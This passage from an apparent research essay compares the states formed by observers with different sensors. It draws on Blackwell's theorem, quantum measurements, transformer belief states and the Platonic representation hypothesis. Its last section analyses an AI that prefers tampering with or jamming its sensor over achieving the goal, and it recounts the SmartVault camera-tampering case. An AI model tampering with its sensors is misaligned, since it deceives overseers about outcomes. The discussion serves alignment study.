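David Blackwell generalised this comparison in a theorem published in 1953. For each sensor, a table κ gives the probability of each reading in each state of the system. Sensor 1 is a *garbling* of sensor 2 if κ₁ = λκ₂, where λ adds noise that depends only on sensor 2's reading. According to the theorem, as stated in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017), sensor 1 is a garbling of sensor 2 exactly when sensor 2 serves every decision-maker at least as well,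 whatever the payoffs and the probabilities of the states.

If sensor 1 is a garbling of sensor 2, someone with sensor 2 can add the noise and then act as they would have with sensor 1, so they can do at least as well. The converse is harder to prove. If sensor 1 is not a garbling of sensor 2, then for some payoffs an observer would do better with sensor 1 than with sensor 2.

The theorem leaves many pairs of sensors unranked. For exact sensors, a garbling is a coarsening, so sensors with incomparable partitions are unranked. Rauh and colleagues also give a noisy pair, which we can picture as two tests for parts on a production line. Half the parts are faulty. Test F flags 90% of the faulty parts and never flags a sound one. Test S clears 90% of the sound parts and never clears a faulty one. Suppose the right decision earns 2 for a faulty part and 1 for a sound part, and a wrong decision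 earns nothing. The average payoff is 1.4 with test F and 1.45 with test S. If the payoffs for faulty and sound parts were swapped, test F would earn 1.45 and test S 1.4.

Neither test is a garbling of the other, because adding noise to a test's results never creates a proof that the test couldn't already give. Only test F can prove that a part is faulty, which it does by flagging the part, and only test S can prove that a part is sound. Both tests provide the same number of bits about the part, so a factory can't choose between them without knowing what its mistakes cost. This supports the view that purposes matter, although here they affect the choice of sensor and not the forecasts that follow from it.

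### A blurred view that earns more

Rauh and colleagues found that blurring a system before a sensor reads it can make the reading more useful. In their example, a system is in state 0, 1 or 2, and an agent gets a single reading of 0 or 1. The blurred version merges states 0 and 1. When the system is in either of them, the sensor reads a state drawn at random from the pair, regardless of which is the true one.

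| State | Probability | Chance of reading 0, direct | Chance of reading 0, blurred | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 for either action |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 for action 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 for action 1 |

With the blurred reading, the agent's best policy is to choose the action that matches it. This earns 3/8 × 2/3 from state 1 and 1/4 from state 2, or 1/2 in total. The same policy is optimal with the direct reading but earns only 3/8 × 1/3 + 1/4, or 3/8.

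The direct reading contains more information about the state, 0.656 bits against 0.311. But much of that information distinguishes state 0 from state 1, which doesn't help here because state 0 never yields a reward. The direct sensor also often gives the same reading for states 1 and 2, which require different actions.

Blackwell's theorem still holds, because garbling adds noise to a sensor's *output*, whereas this example blurs its *input*. An agent told exactly whether the system was in state 2 would earn 5/8, more than with either reading, so the example doesn't show that knowing less is better. Rauh and colleagues note that the puzzle arises only when the agent can't observe the merged state directly. But we can't tell which of two noisy sensors to prefer from the number of bits or the fineness of the input. We therefore can't argue that the finest available sensor gives the "real" states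 by assuming that it is the most useful.

### Why observers may need to pool histories

Exchanging forecasts may not be enough for two observers to combine what they know. The problem is not limited to the coin and its delayed copy, where exchanging states achieved nothing. Tang and Zhang compare a predictor that distinguishes two situations with one that lumps them together, where the chance of the event is 1/2 in both situations. Both predictors always assign the event a probability of 1/2, but only the first has information that might become useful when combined with another observer's. DeGroot and Fienberg used two weather forecasters in the early 1980s to illustrate that calibrated forecasters can differ in how much they know, as *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) recounts.

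Different forecasts can also be hard to combine. In microstate 11 of the two-bit system, the X-observer gives a probability of 0.45 that both bits will be 1, and the Y-observer gives 0.35. The correct probability given both readings is 0.63, but no weighted average of the two forecasts can exceed 0.45. Leifer and Spekkens discuss another rule, which multiplies the two forecasts, divides by the probability that both observers started with, and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a starting probability of 0.25, this rule gives about 0.57. If each observer instead reports its probabilities for all four microstates at the next tick, the same rule gives exactly 0.63, because the two current readings are independent given the next microstate. They are not independent given only whether both bits will be 1. The forecasts alone aren't enough to tell whether the readings are independent in this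 way. Leifer and Spekkens conclude that no simple function of the observers' states works as a universal rule.

The observers could also tell each other how they group situations. Suppose there are three equally common types. One observer groups A with B and gives them a chance of 0.3, and gives C a chance of 0.7. The other gives A a chance of 0.1, and groups B with C and gives them 0.6. Since A and B average 0.3 and A is 0.1, B must be 0.5. Tang and Zhang point out that both observers now know the chance for every type, though neither knew all three before.

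With four equally common types, this can fail completely:

| Type | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | One possible truth | Another possible truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

Both forecasters are calibrated whichever possibility is true. Together they can identify the type of every case, but their forecasts don't determine the chance for any of the four types.

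Tang and Zhang give a test for whether two forecasters can improve on their forecasts in this way. It uses a graph with a dot for each group that either forecaster uses and a line between any two dots whose groups share a type. The forecasters can improve exactly when removing some single dot would split a connected piece of the graph. Removing a middle dot splits the chain from the three-type example, but the ring from the four-type example stays connected whichever dot is removed. The X-observer and the Y-observer of the two bits form the same ring, so even a complete list of their groupings and forecasts would not determine the joint forecasts.

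The remedy is to line up the two records and count how often the event follows each pair of readings. The observers don't always need to keep every reading. In the delayed-copy example, the latest toss is enough, but the X-observer can't tell from its own record that the toss is worth keeping.

This is a difficulty for the view that adequate sensors recover the same state, if observers are expected to reach the joint state by comparing the states they already have. Natural latents avoid it only because each observer can already read the shared variable from its own record.

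### Measurements that nobody can combine

For exact classical sensors, a joint observer is always possible in principle, because any two partitions have a common refinement. Quantum measurements don't always allow a joint observer.

A *qubit* is the simplest quantum system, such as the polarisation of a single photon. An observer chooses an angle, measures, and gets 0 or 1. A qubit in the state written |0⟩ always gives 0 at angle 0, but gives 0 or 1 with even odds at angle π/2. A qubit in the state |+⟩ gives 0 or 1 with even odds at angle 0, and always gives 0 at angle π/2.

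*Guide to Mathematical Concepts of Quantum Theory* (2008) defines a quantum counterpart of garbling, in which a fixed rule turns the statistics of one measurement into those of another for every state of the system. The measurement at angle π/2 is not a garbling of the one at angle 0, because the states |+⟩ and |−⟩ both give even odds at angle 0 but opposite, certain results at π/2, and no fixed rule can turn identical statistics into different ones. The two tests for faulty parts are similar in this respect, but a factory can run both on one part, while no single quantum measurement has both the angle 0 and angle π/2 measurements as garblings.

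Quantum states can conflict in a way that classical forecasts can't. Leifer and Spekkens derive a condition for compatibility that Brun, Finkelstein and Mermin had proposed. It implies that two different *pure* states, which describe a system as fully as quantum theory allows, are never compatible. Suppose Wanda assigns |0⟩ to a qubit and Theo assigns |+⟩. Wanda is certain of the result of a measurement in the |0⟩, |1⟩ basis, while Theo gives each result a probability of one half. For a measurement in the |+⟩, |−⟩ basis, Theo is certain and Wanda gives even odds. Classical forecasts like these would be compatible, because someone who pooled the evidence could be certain of both results, but no quantum state gives certainty about both.

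This is the nearest thing to a real contradiction, and it favours the view that different measurements give incompatible descriptions. But the conflict is between the states the two observers assign to the qubit, and their evidence can still be consistent. In one of Leifer and Spekkens's examples, Wanda knows how somebody prepared the qubit and Theo knows the result of a later measurement. Both facts can be true, and the two observers can record them together, but no single state of the qubit reflects both, at least in the formalism that Leifer and Spekkens use.

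### One source measured at many angles

Predictive states also change drastically with the measurement angle. In *Measurement-Induced Randomness and Structure in Controlled Qubit Processes*, Venegas-Li, Jurgens and Crutchfield (2019) calculated what an observer would see when measuring every qubit from a source at the same angle, for 500 angles between 0 and π. A hidden controller with three states makes the source emit one qubit per tick. From the first state, the controller either stays there and emits |+⟩ or moves to the second and emits |0⟩. From the second, it always emits |0⟩ and moves to the third. From the third, it emits |+⟩ or |0⟩ and returns to the first. Each choice is 50-50.

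| What the observer reads | Causal states | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kind of qubit the source emitted | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Result at angle 0 or π | infinitely many, but countable | about 3.7 | 0.681 |
| Result at angle π/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.601 |
| Result at a typical angle | uncountably many | infinite | above or below 0.75 |

(Venegas-Li and colleagues give 0.6813 bits as the memory at angles 0 and π. That figure is in fact the uncertainty about the next reading, and the entropy of the causal states comes to about 3.7 bits.)

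At angle 0, a reading of 1 can come only from |+⟩, which always leaves the controller in its first state. The observer then counts the 0s since the last 1, much like the symbol-observer of the A/B machine. At π/4, both kinds of qubit give 0 with the same probability, about 0.854, so the readings are tosses of a biased coin and carry no information about the controller. At most other angles, each reading gives some information about the controller's state but never determines it, so the observer's uncertainty never resets.

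Venegas-Li and Crutchfield (2022) prove in *Optimality and Complexity in Measured Quantum-State Stochastic Processes* that whenever a source emits only two kinds of qubit, some measurement produces a memoryless record like the one at π/4. The claim that uncountably many states are typical rests partly on a conjecture that Blackwell made in 1957. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield know of no exception among measured qubit sources, but nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

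These results show how strongly a state can depend on the measurement, since the same source can have anywhere from one causal state to uncountably many. They don't show observers contradicting each other. Someone who knew the controller's state could forecast the readings at either of two angles, even though measuring a qubit at one angle disturbs the result at the other. Each observer's forecast is an average of that person's forecasts for the observer's own angle, taken over the controller's possible states. This argument holds because a classical controller runs the source and the qubits are not entangled with one another.

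With entangled qubits, the argument can fail. Suppose two people each receive one qubit of an entangled pair and measure it at one of two angles. Call the first person's possible results A and A′ and the second person's B and B′, each of them +1 or −1. If all four values existed together, then

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

would always be 2 or −2, because one of the brackets is zero and the other is 2 or −2. Its average could not exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts an average of up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments have exceeded 2. So, assuming that one person's choice of angle doesn't affect the other's result, no joint distribution covers all four readings. This is a version of Bell's theorem. It means that there could be no joint observer whose forecasts average out to everyone else's. Even here, any two people who actually measure their qubits have an ordinary joint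 record, and quantum theory gives them consistent forecasts for it.

### Sensors that disturb the system

In Venegas-Li and Crutchfield's set-up, measuring a qubit affects neither the source nor the other qubits. But an observer who measures the same system repeatedly may change later readings. If a qubit starts in |0⟩ and someone measures it only on the third tick, at angle 0, the result is always 0. If someone also measures it at angle π/2 on the second tick, the third-tick result is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even if nobody looks at the second-tick result.

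This breaks a rule that ordinary processes obey. Summing the probabilities over all possible second readings should give the probabilities that apply when there is no second reading. Kolmogorov's extension theorem, which builds a whole process from the probabilities of finite sequences, depends on this rule. Venegas-Li and Crutchfield identify the theorem's breakdown as the main obstacle to extending the classical idea of a process to quantum systems.

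A sensor can disturb a classical system as well as a quantum one. Suppose a coin sits in a box with two sensors. The window sensor shows which side is up, and the shaking sensor rattles the box before showing which side is up. An observer with only the window sensor sees the same side forever and forecasts it with certainty. If the shaking sensor also runs, the coin lands at random at each time step, and the right forecast gives each side a probability of 1/2. An observer using both sensors is therefore watching a different process from an observer using the window sensor alone, so the window observer's forecast isn't an average of the joint observer's forecasts.

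The two forecasts conflict only if they concern the same circumstances. If the shaking sensor is on and the window-observer doesn't know it, that observer is wrong to be certain. An observer who does know can forecast the same side if nobody shakes the box and even odds if somebody does. This forecast treats using a sensor as an action, and the resulting states are those of an epsilon-transducer. The same approach works for a qubit, because quantum theory gives the probability of every sequence of results for every sequence of measurements. Both cases support the view that states depend on actions as well as readings.

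## Whether trained AI systems with different inputs form the same states

If adequate sensors recover the same state, AI systems that learn about the same world from different inputs should form the same states. If states depend on the sensor, the systems should differ wherever their inputs carry different information. Researchers can look for either result by recording each network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input.

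### Reading a predictive state from a network

The clearest evidence comes from artificial processes whose predictive states researchers can calculate. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol from processes with a few hidden states. An ideal observer tracks a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. For the A/B machine, the belief state is the chance that the machine is in B, a point on a line from 0 to 1. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular hidden state.

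For each input sequence, Shai and colleagues recorded the activations a and calculated the exact belief state b. They then used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c such that

b ≈ Wa + c.

If this map also works on sequences left out of the regression, anyone can read the belief state from the activations with weighted sums. The Mess3 process has three hidden states and three symbols, and its belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. A flat slice through the network's 64-dimensional activations reproduced this fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input.

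On a second process, the network represented more than the probabilities of the next symbol, which are all its training directly rewarded. This process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished histories that differ only in their predictions further ahead, as the definition of causal states requires.

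The finding isn't limited to one network design. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, contain the same geometry. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) used a process with a compact quantum description and found that both transformers and recurrent networks matched the belief states of that description much better than those of a classical model with a three-symbol memory.

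### Similar geometry and the same partition

Two networks have similar *geometry* if they place the same inputs at similar distances from one another. They have the same *predictive partition* if they treat exactly the same histories as equivalent. Two networks can have either property without the other.

A linear map from a network's states to the A/B machine's belief states can fit well even when the two partition histories differently. Suppose a network stores only whether the number of ones since the last 0 is zero, one, or two or more. The best linear map from these three states to the exact belief state has an R² of about 0.97, even though there are infinitely many belief states. If the network stores only whether the last symbol was a 0, the R² is 0.86.

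Conversely, two networks can have identical partitions but different nearest neighbours. Suppose one network stores the count of ones and another stores the probability that the next symbol is a 0. Each count gives a different probability, so the partitions are identical. But the probabilities get closer together as the count rises, so the two nearest neighbours of a count of 1 are counts 0 and 2 in the first network and counts 2 and 3 in the second.

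*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that histories with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions. Geometry is therefore good evidence about *approximate* states but weaker evidence about exact ones. Finding out which histories a network merges requires a direct test.

### Changing the process or the symbols

Large language models form belief states for processes that appear only in their prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 artificial processes, most of them designed for the study. For each sequence, they fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the belief states on 1,000 of the last 5,000 positions and tested it on the rest. At the best layer of each model, R² ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced the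 belief state in the activations with another, the model's predictions shifted towards those implied by the new one.

The experiments also varied the process. A map fitted from activations on one version's data to that version's belief states worked well. Maps from the same activations to the belief states of a similar version also worked well, but maps to those of a dissimilar version did worse. This fits the idea that the network's state depends on the process that produces its input. But the maps for other versions worked better than they should have if the activations contained only the right belief state, so the activations also held more general information about the sequence. The models' predictions were also imperfect, and the median accuracy of one 9-billion-parameter model matched that of a predictor that uses only the last three to five symbols.

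Hiding some of the output symbols is closer to changing the sensor. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (*Beliefs in feedback*, 2026) simulated two agents, each receiving the other's actions as input. An observer who sees both agents' actions can keep a separate belief about each agent, which takes 8 dimensions in total. If one agent's actions are hidden, the observer can no longer separate the evidence about the two agents and must track combinations of their hidden states, which takes about 22 dimensions.

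Small transformers trained on these data followed the same pattern. On average, it took 16 dimensions to account for 95% of the variation in the final layer's activations when everything was visible, and 27 when one agent was hidden. The averages cover five randomly drawn versions of the process, and the network with less information used more dimensions in all ten comparisons. This is similar to the A/B machine, where the observer with the worse sensor needed more states. The result favours the view that states depend on the sensor, but we can't tell from the number of dimensions whether one network's state determines the other's.

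### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument for convergence concerns networks trained on photographs and networks trained on text. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks grow and learn from more varied data, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever the type of input. They named the hypothesis after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall.

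Huh and colleagues imagine a world of discrete events, each of which a camera or a text records without losing information. Some networks learn to place two observations close together if they tend to occur near each other in time. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures occur together as often as their descriptions do, so a network trained on the pictures and one trained on the descriptions learn the same similarities. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument holds strictly only when observations lose no information, and that touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour.

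Huh and colleagues tested the hypothesis with a measure called *mutual nearest-neighbour alignment*. For each of n captioned pictures, they found the k other pictures that the vision network places closest to it, and the k other captions that the language network places closest to its caption. The score is the fraction of pictures in the first list whose captions are in the second, averaged over all n pictures. It is 1 if the lists always match and about k/n if they are unrelated, which is about 0.01 for the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and k = 10 that they used. Better language models tended to have higher alignment with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. The researchers left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a major difference.

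Later tests used newer models and more data. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the measurement with up to 15 million pictures. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, added data with better captions and comparisons between models of the same type. All the scores below use k = 10.

| Models compared | Pictures and captions | Score | Source |
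|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | 1,024 from Wikipedia | up to 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 1,024 from Wikipedia | up to 0.143 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Vision and language | 1,024 with clean, human-written captions | above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two vision models | 1,024 from Wikipedia | up to 0.538 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two language models | 1,024 from Wikipedia | about 0.5 | Herbst and colleagues |
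| Vision and language | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.135 | Koepke and colleagues |
| The same two models | 15 million from the web | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |

The last score is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for a collection that large. But pairs of models with the same type of input kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 when the collection grew to millions, so having more pictures to choose from doesn't fully explain the fall.

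### How the measure can produce agreement

The score could fall as the collection grows even if the networks haven't changed and their partitions were incomparable all along. Suppose a collection contains ten kinds of object, with 100 pictures of each. Two networks agree about the kinds, but within each kind one sorts by pose and the other by colour, and pose and colour are unrelated. With k = 99, every picture's neighbours in both networks are the other 99 of its kind, so the score is 1. With k = 10, a picture's neighbours in the two networks are drawn from the same 99 but overlap only by chance, so the score is about 0.10. If the collection grows to 10,000 pictures of each kind and k stays at 10, the score falls to about 0.001.

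Koepke and colleagues found a similar pattern. When k was always 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable as the collection grew. In a collection of 1,024, ten neighbours are also about 1%, so the original test mostly measured agreement about broad categories. On a standard set of labelled photographs, longer captions brought the two types of model closer together, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues compare the result to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's *Umwelten*, the different perceptual worlds of animals with different senses.

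Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that the recent models scoring highest on several reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were no longer more closely aligned with vision models than weaker ones were. Herbst and colleagues' results partly conflict with this. Across 21 language models, they found a correlation of 0.66 between scores on a general-knowledge test and alignment with vision models when the captions were detailed. The correlation was still 0.59 with captions cut to a tenth of their length, but only 0.46 on the Wikipedia data, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. But they also used ten neighbours among 1,024 pictures, so their result concerns broad categories. Better language models may well align more closely with vision models on these categories without aligning on finer distinctions.

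Larger networks can also score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger networks have more pairs. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for such effects by comparing scores with those expected if there were no alignment. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), neighbour overlap still grew with model size after this correction, but a measure of overall similarity largely stopped growing. Shi and colleagues rank the ways of comparing representations from weak to strong, and argue that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement while the evidence for it shows one of the weakest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical worry that some of the agreement may be spurious correlation rather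 than representation of the same thing.

### When the training data are shared

Text is not fully independent of vision, because people who could see wrote most of the descriptions that language models learn from. A language model can therefore pick up visual categories without sensing light. Koepke and colleagues say we should expect vision and language models to agree about broad categories anyway, because their internet data overlap. Such agreement is therefore weaker evidence for a sensor-independent state than agreement between, for example, a camera and a chemical detector would be.

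The strongest recent result for convergence also depends on shared information. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a version of the hypothesis for networks that learn to give similar representations to paired inputs, such as two captions of one photograph. The theorem assumes that each type of input determines the state of the world, and that the training pairs link the same world states equally often for every type. Training then poses the same optimisation problem for each network, written in different symbols. If the solution is unique up to rotation, the networks' representations differ only by a rotation. A rotation preserves all distances, so in this case networks with similar geometry also merge exactly the same world states.

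The first assumption rules out inadequate sensors, much as the conditions for delay embedding do. Balestriero and LeCun also consider details specific to one type of input, such as a photograph's viewpoint or a caption's choice of words. They prove that any part of a representation devoted to these details can't align with another type of input. Training on pairs improves alignment by discarding these details. But they point out that a system that acts through a camera has to keep track of its viewpoint. It needs the viewpoint to predict its next image, so the viewpoint is part of its predictive state. The networks therefore agree partly because they leave out details that an agent with a camera would need.

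In the largest experiment, a text network with 109 million parameters reached an alignment score of 0.184 on the Wikipedia data, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. The network was trained on texts for 940 million web images, with texts for the same image grouped together. An automatic captioner had generated two of the three texts for each image from the image itself. Although the network never received a picture, pictures had shaped both its sentences and their grouping. In a smaller experiment with human-written captions, grouping captions by photograph raised the score from 0.047 to 0.062. Grouping texts by image clearly improves alignment, but it does so with information from the other sensor.

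Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues are more pessimistic. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), they report that no linear map aligns existing vision and language representations, and argue that the mismatch comes from the data, so larger models won't remove it. A linear map can still carry enough information for a caption without carrying everything in either representation. Balestriero and LeCun used one to build a working image captioner.

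### When the screen is taken for the state

*The GUI Is Not the State* (September 2026) presents a benchmark that tests what happens when a system treats its current observation as the state. It studies models that predict a phone's next screen from the current screen and an action. Suppose a user copies either an address or a phone number and then opens the same blank note. The screen is identical in both cases, but "paste" will insert different text.

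The benchmark contains 800 such pairs from real Android apps. In each pair, two different histories lead to the same screen, but the same next action then produces different outcomes. The hidden difference may be the location of a file, the contents of the clipboard, the order of a list or the status of a timer. A model passes only if it predicts both outcomes correctly. The table gives the range of results for two models with 8 billion parameters across the four kinds of hidden state.

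| What the model receives besides the next action | Pairs with both outcomes right |
|---|---|
| Current screen | 0% |
| Current screen and full history | 0–51% |
| Current screen and a state inferred from the history | 68–86.5% |
| Current screen and the true hidden state | 84–100% |

The zero in the first row is almost guaranteed, since a model that gets the same input twice has no basis for giving different answers. In the second row, the history contained the missing information, but the models made little use of it except when the question was about the clipboard. A model can therefore have an adequate record and still fail to form the right state from it.

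The gap between the second row and the last two overstates how much a compact state helps by itself. The software that passed the state to the models first worked out what the action would do, while models given the raw history had no such help. The separate network that inferred the state had also learned from labelled examples of the hidden states, so it didn't discover them unaided. The benefit was smaller on a general test of phone tasks, where adding the inferred state raised one agent's success rate from 58.6% to 60.3% and another's from 44.8% to 47.4%.

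The benchmark shows that the partition given by a sensor's current reading can be much too coarse for prediction, even when the reading is as detailed as a screenshot. It covers only prediction of the next screen and doesn't compare the states of two systems.

### A more direct experiment

The most direct test of convergence would put agents with separate sensors in one environment and check whether each agent's state can be computed from the other's. Small artificial systems are the best place to start, because experimenters can calculate exactly which states ideal predictors would form. They would train one network on each sensor's record, with no shared data, then run both networks on the same new episodes and train decoders to predict each network's state from the other's. The table shows how many bits of each ideal state should remain unknown when the other is known.

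| Sensors | First state (bits) | Unknown given the second | Second state (bits) | Unknown given the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit X; independent bit Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A/B machine's hidden state and symbols; symbols only | 1 | 0.644 | 2.711 | 2.355 |
| Sign of an oscillator's position; sign of its momentum, both read every quarter period | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first pair of networks should share nothing, the second pair a little and the third pair everything. It would also be useful to include systems with a natural latent that both sensors can read, because the networks' states should match on the latent and differ on the rest. If the agents also act, they should follow the same sequence of actions. Otherwise the decoder might pick up differences in how the agents act, which is why Baltieri and colleagues advise researchers to ask first whether a learned state describes the environment,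 the agent or both.

The decoder has to read the network's *state*, not just anything in its activations. Suppose one network receives the coin tosses from the delayed-copy example, while another receives the copy. The first network's ideal predictive state is trivial, but its activations contain the toss it has just received. A decoder could use that toss to predict the next reading of the copy perfectly, and the experimenters would wrongly conclude that the network had formed the joint state. To avoid this, they could alter the part of the activations that the decoder uses and check whether the network's own predictions change, as Balcells and colleagues did.

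A linear decoder could also miss a correspondence that a more flexible one would find, as with the networks that stored a count and a probability. The experimenters should try both kinds and test them on episodes held out from training. They should also check which histories each network treats as equivalent, because a decoder that is accurate on average can still merge states whose difference matters only in rare cases.

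## Comparing the preferences of humans and AI systems that sense differently

An observer's predictive states depend on its sensor, and the thing an agent cares about may vary within a single state. This makes it hard to tell whether a person and an AI system that sense different things want the same things.

### When a utility fits an observer's states

A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes more. An observer can write a utility function on its own states only if each state determines the utility. In the system of two independent bits, the X-observer can write a utility function that is 1 when X is 1 and 0 when X is 0. The Y-observer can't, because X can be either 0 or 1 in each of the Y-observer's states.

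An observer in this position can still calculate an *expected value*, the average utility over everything that could be true when it is in state s:

V(s) = Σ P(w | s) · u(w), summed over every microstate w.

For the Y-observer, V is 0.5 in both states. A modeller can always make the utility fit the states by using it to label them, as reward-based bisimulation does, but then the observer may be unable to tell which state it is in.

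Unlike a utility, an expected value depends on the probabilities P(w | s), which the agent's own actions can change. Suppose a person wants X to be 1, and an AI system reads only Y, which equals X 90% of the time. If X is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance that X is 1 is 0.9 when Y is 1 and 0.1 when Y is 0. The AI uses these two numbers in place of the person's utility. Now suppose the AI can set Y directly, without affecting X.

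| What the AI does | True chance that X is 1 | Average substitute utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Raises the chance that X is 1 to 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.692 |
| Makes X equal 1 for certain | 1 | 0.82 |
| Sets Y to 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The substitute ranks the first three actions correctly, but it ranks tampering above all of them, including the action that gives the person exactly what they want. This is because the sensor reads 0 a tenth of the time even when X is certainly 1, whereas an AI that sets Y never sees a 0.

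The AI could avoid this mistake by remembering that it had set Y and using 0.5 in that case. The states of an epsilon-transducer take past actions into account, but whether the AI's predictive states make this correction automatically depends on the later readings. Suppose X never changes and the AI gets a fresh reading at every tick. After one untampered reading of 1, the next reading is 1 with probability 0.82. If the AI overrides the first reading instead, the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so tampering leads to a different state.

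But if the AI jams the sensor permanently, every later reading is 1 whatever came before, so all histories that include the jamming give the same predictions and share one predictive state. The AI may have had good evidence about X, but its minimal predictive state no longer contains any. The expected value of that state also depends on when the AI jams the sensor. It is 0.5 if the AI always jams the sensor before taking a reading, and 0.1 if it takes one reading and jams the sensor only when that reading is 0.

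Christiano, Cotra and Xu describe a similar problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). In their imaginary SmartVault, an AI guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage people would rate most highly. Tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake can score as well as stopping a thief. They argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, since it couldn't otherwise predict the footage so accurately.

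This holds for the tampering, but the jammed sensor shows that it may not hold for the diamond. If the diamond will never affect the footage again, a predictor can forecast the footage perfectly without tracking where the diamond is. Such a predictor could still reveal that the camera was no longer showing the room, which Christiano and colleagues consider enough to reject the plan, but it might contain no information about whether the diamond was safe.

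### Opposite choices from the same goal

Different sensors can also hide that two agents want the same thing. Suppose a button switches X between 0 and 1. The person reads X exactly and wants it to be 1. Two AI systems read only Y, and one wants X to be 1 while the other wants it to be 0. Each agent presses the button if it thinks X probably has a value it doesn't want.

| X and Y | Share of cases | Person who wants X = 1 | AI that wants X = 1 | AI that wants X = 0 |
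|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 45% | waits | waits | presses |
| 0 and 0 | 45% | presses | presses | waits |
| 1 and 0 | 5% | waits | presses | waits |
| 0 and 1 | 5% | presses | waits | presses |

In 10% of cases, the AI that shares the person's goal makes the opposite choice from the person, and the AI with the opposite goal makes the same choice. Somebody who saw only those cases would wrongly conclude that the second AI shares the person's goal and the first doesn't. Over many cases the two are easy to tell apart, because the first agrees with the person 90% of the time and the second 10%. But if Y were independent of X, neither AI would have a reason to prefer pressing or waiting, and no number of trials would reveal their goals.

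Agents with different goals can even agree in every tested case. An AI whose goal is simply Y = 1 ranks the first three actions in the earlier table as the person does, and their rankings differ only once tampering is included. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both in every training situation. They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that does well in such an environment, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere.

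### Values about things that nobody observes

The person in these examples has an unusually easy task, because they can read the thing they care about. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that most human values concern things people have to infer from the light and sound that reach them, such as trees, cars and other people. People also want others to be happy, not just to look happy. Someone may hope that a person who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, and never find out.

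The person's utility can therefore vary within a single one of their own predictive states. Like the AI that reads Y, the person can act only on the utility's expected value, but they want the utility itself to be high. Even if a person and an AI had identical sensors and predictive states, comparing those states would leave out some of what the person wants.

Wentworth adds that some things people value may not exist. A person who wants ghosts to be happy has a utility that makes sense within their own model of the world, but an AI with a more accurate model may have no variable that corresponds to a ghost. The utility may then be undefined in the AI's model, but the AI would predict badly if it adopted the person's model instead.

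There are four main responses to these problems, and researchers often combine them.

### Using the joint observer's states

A person and an AI could pool their readings and define both of their utilities over the joint observer's states. If the AI that reads Y also received the person's readings of X, setting Y would no longer mislead it.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study a similar model, in which a person and an AI assistant act in the same world but receive separate observations. The two share a reward function, defined on the states of the world and the actions taken, but only the person knows what it rewards. Different sensors can therefore lead to different beliefs about how well things are going, but not to different goals.

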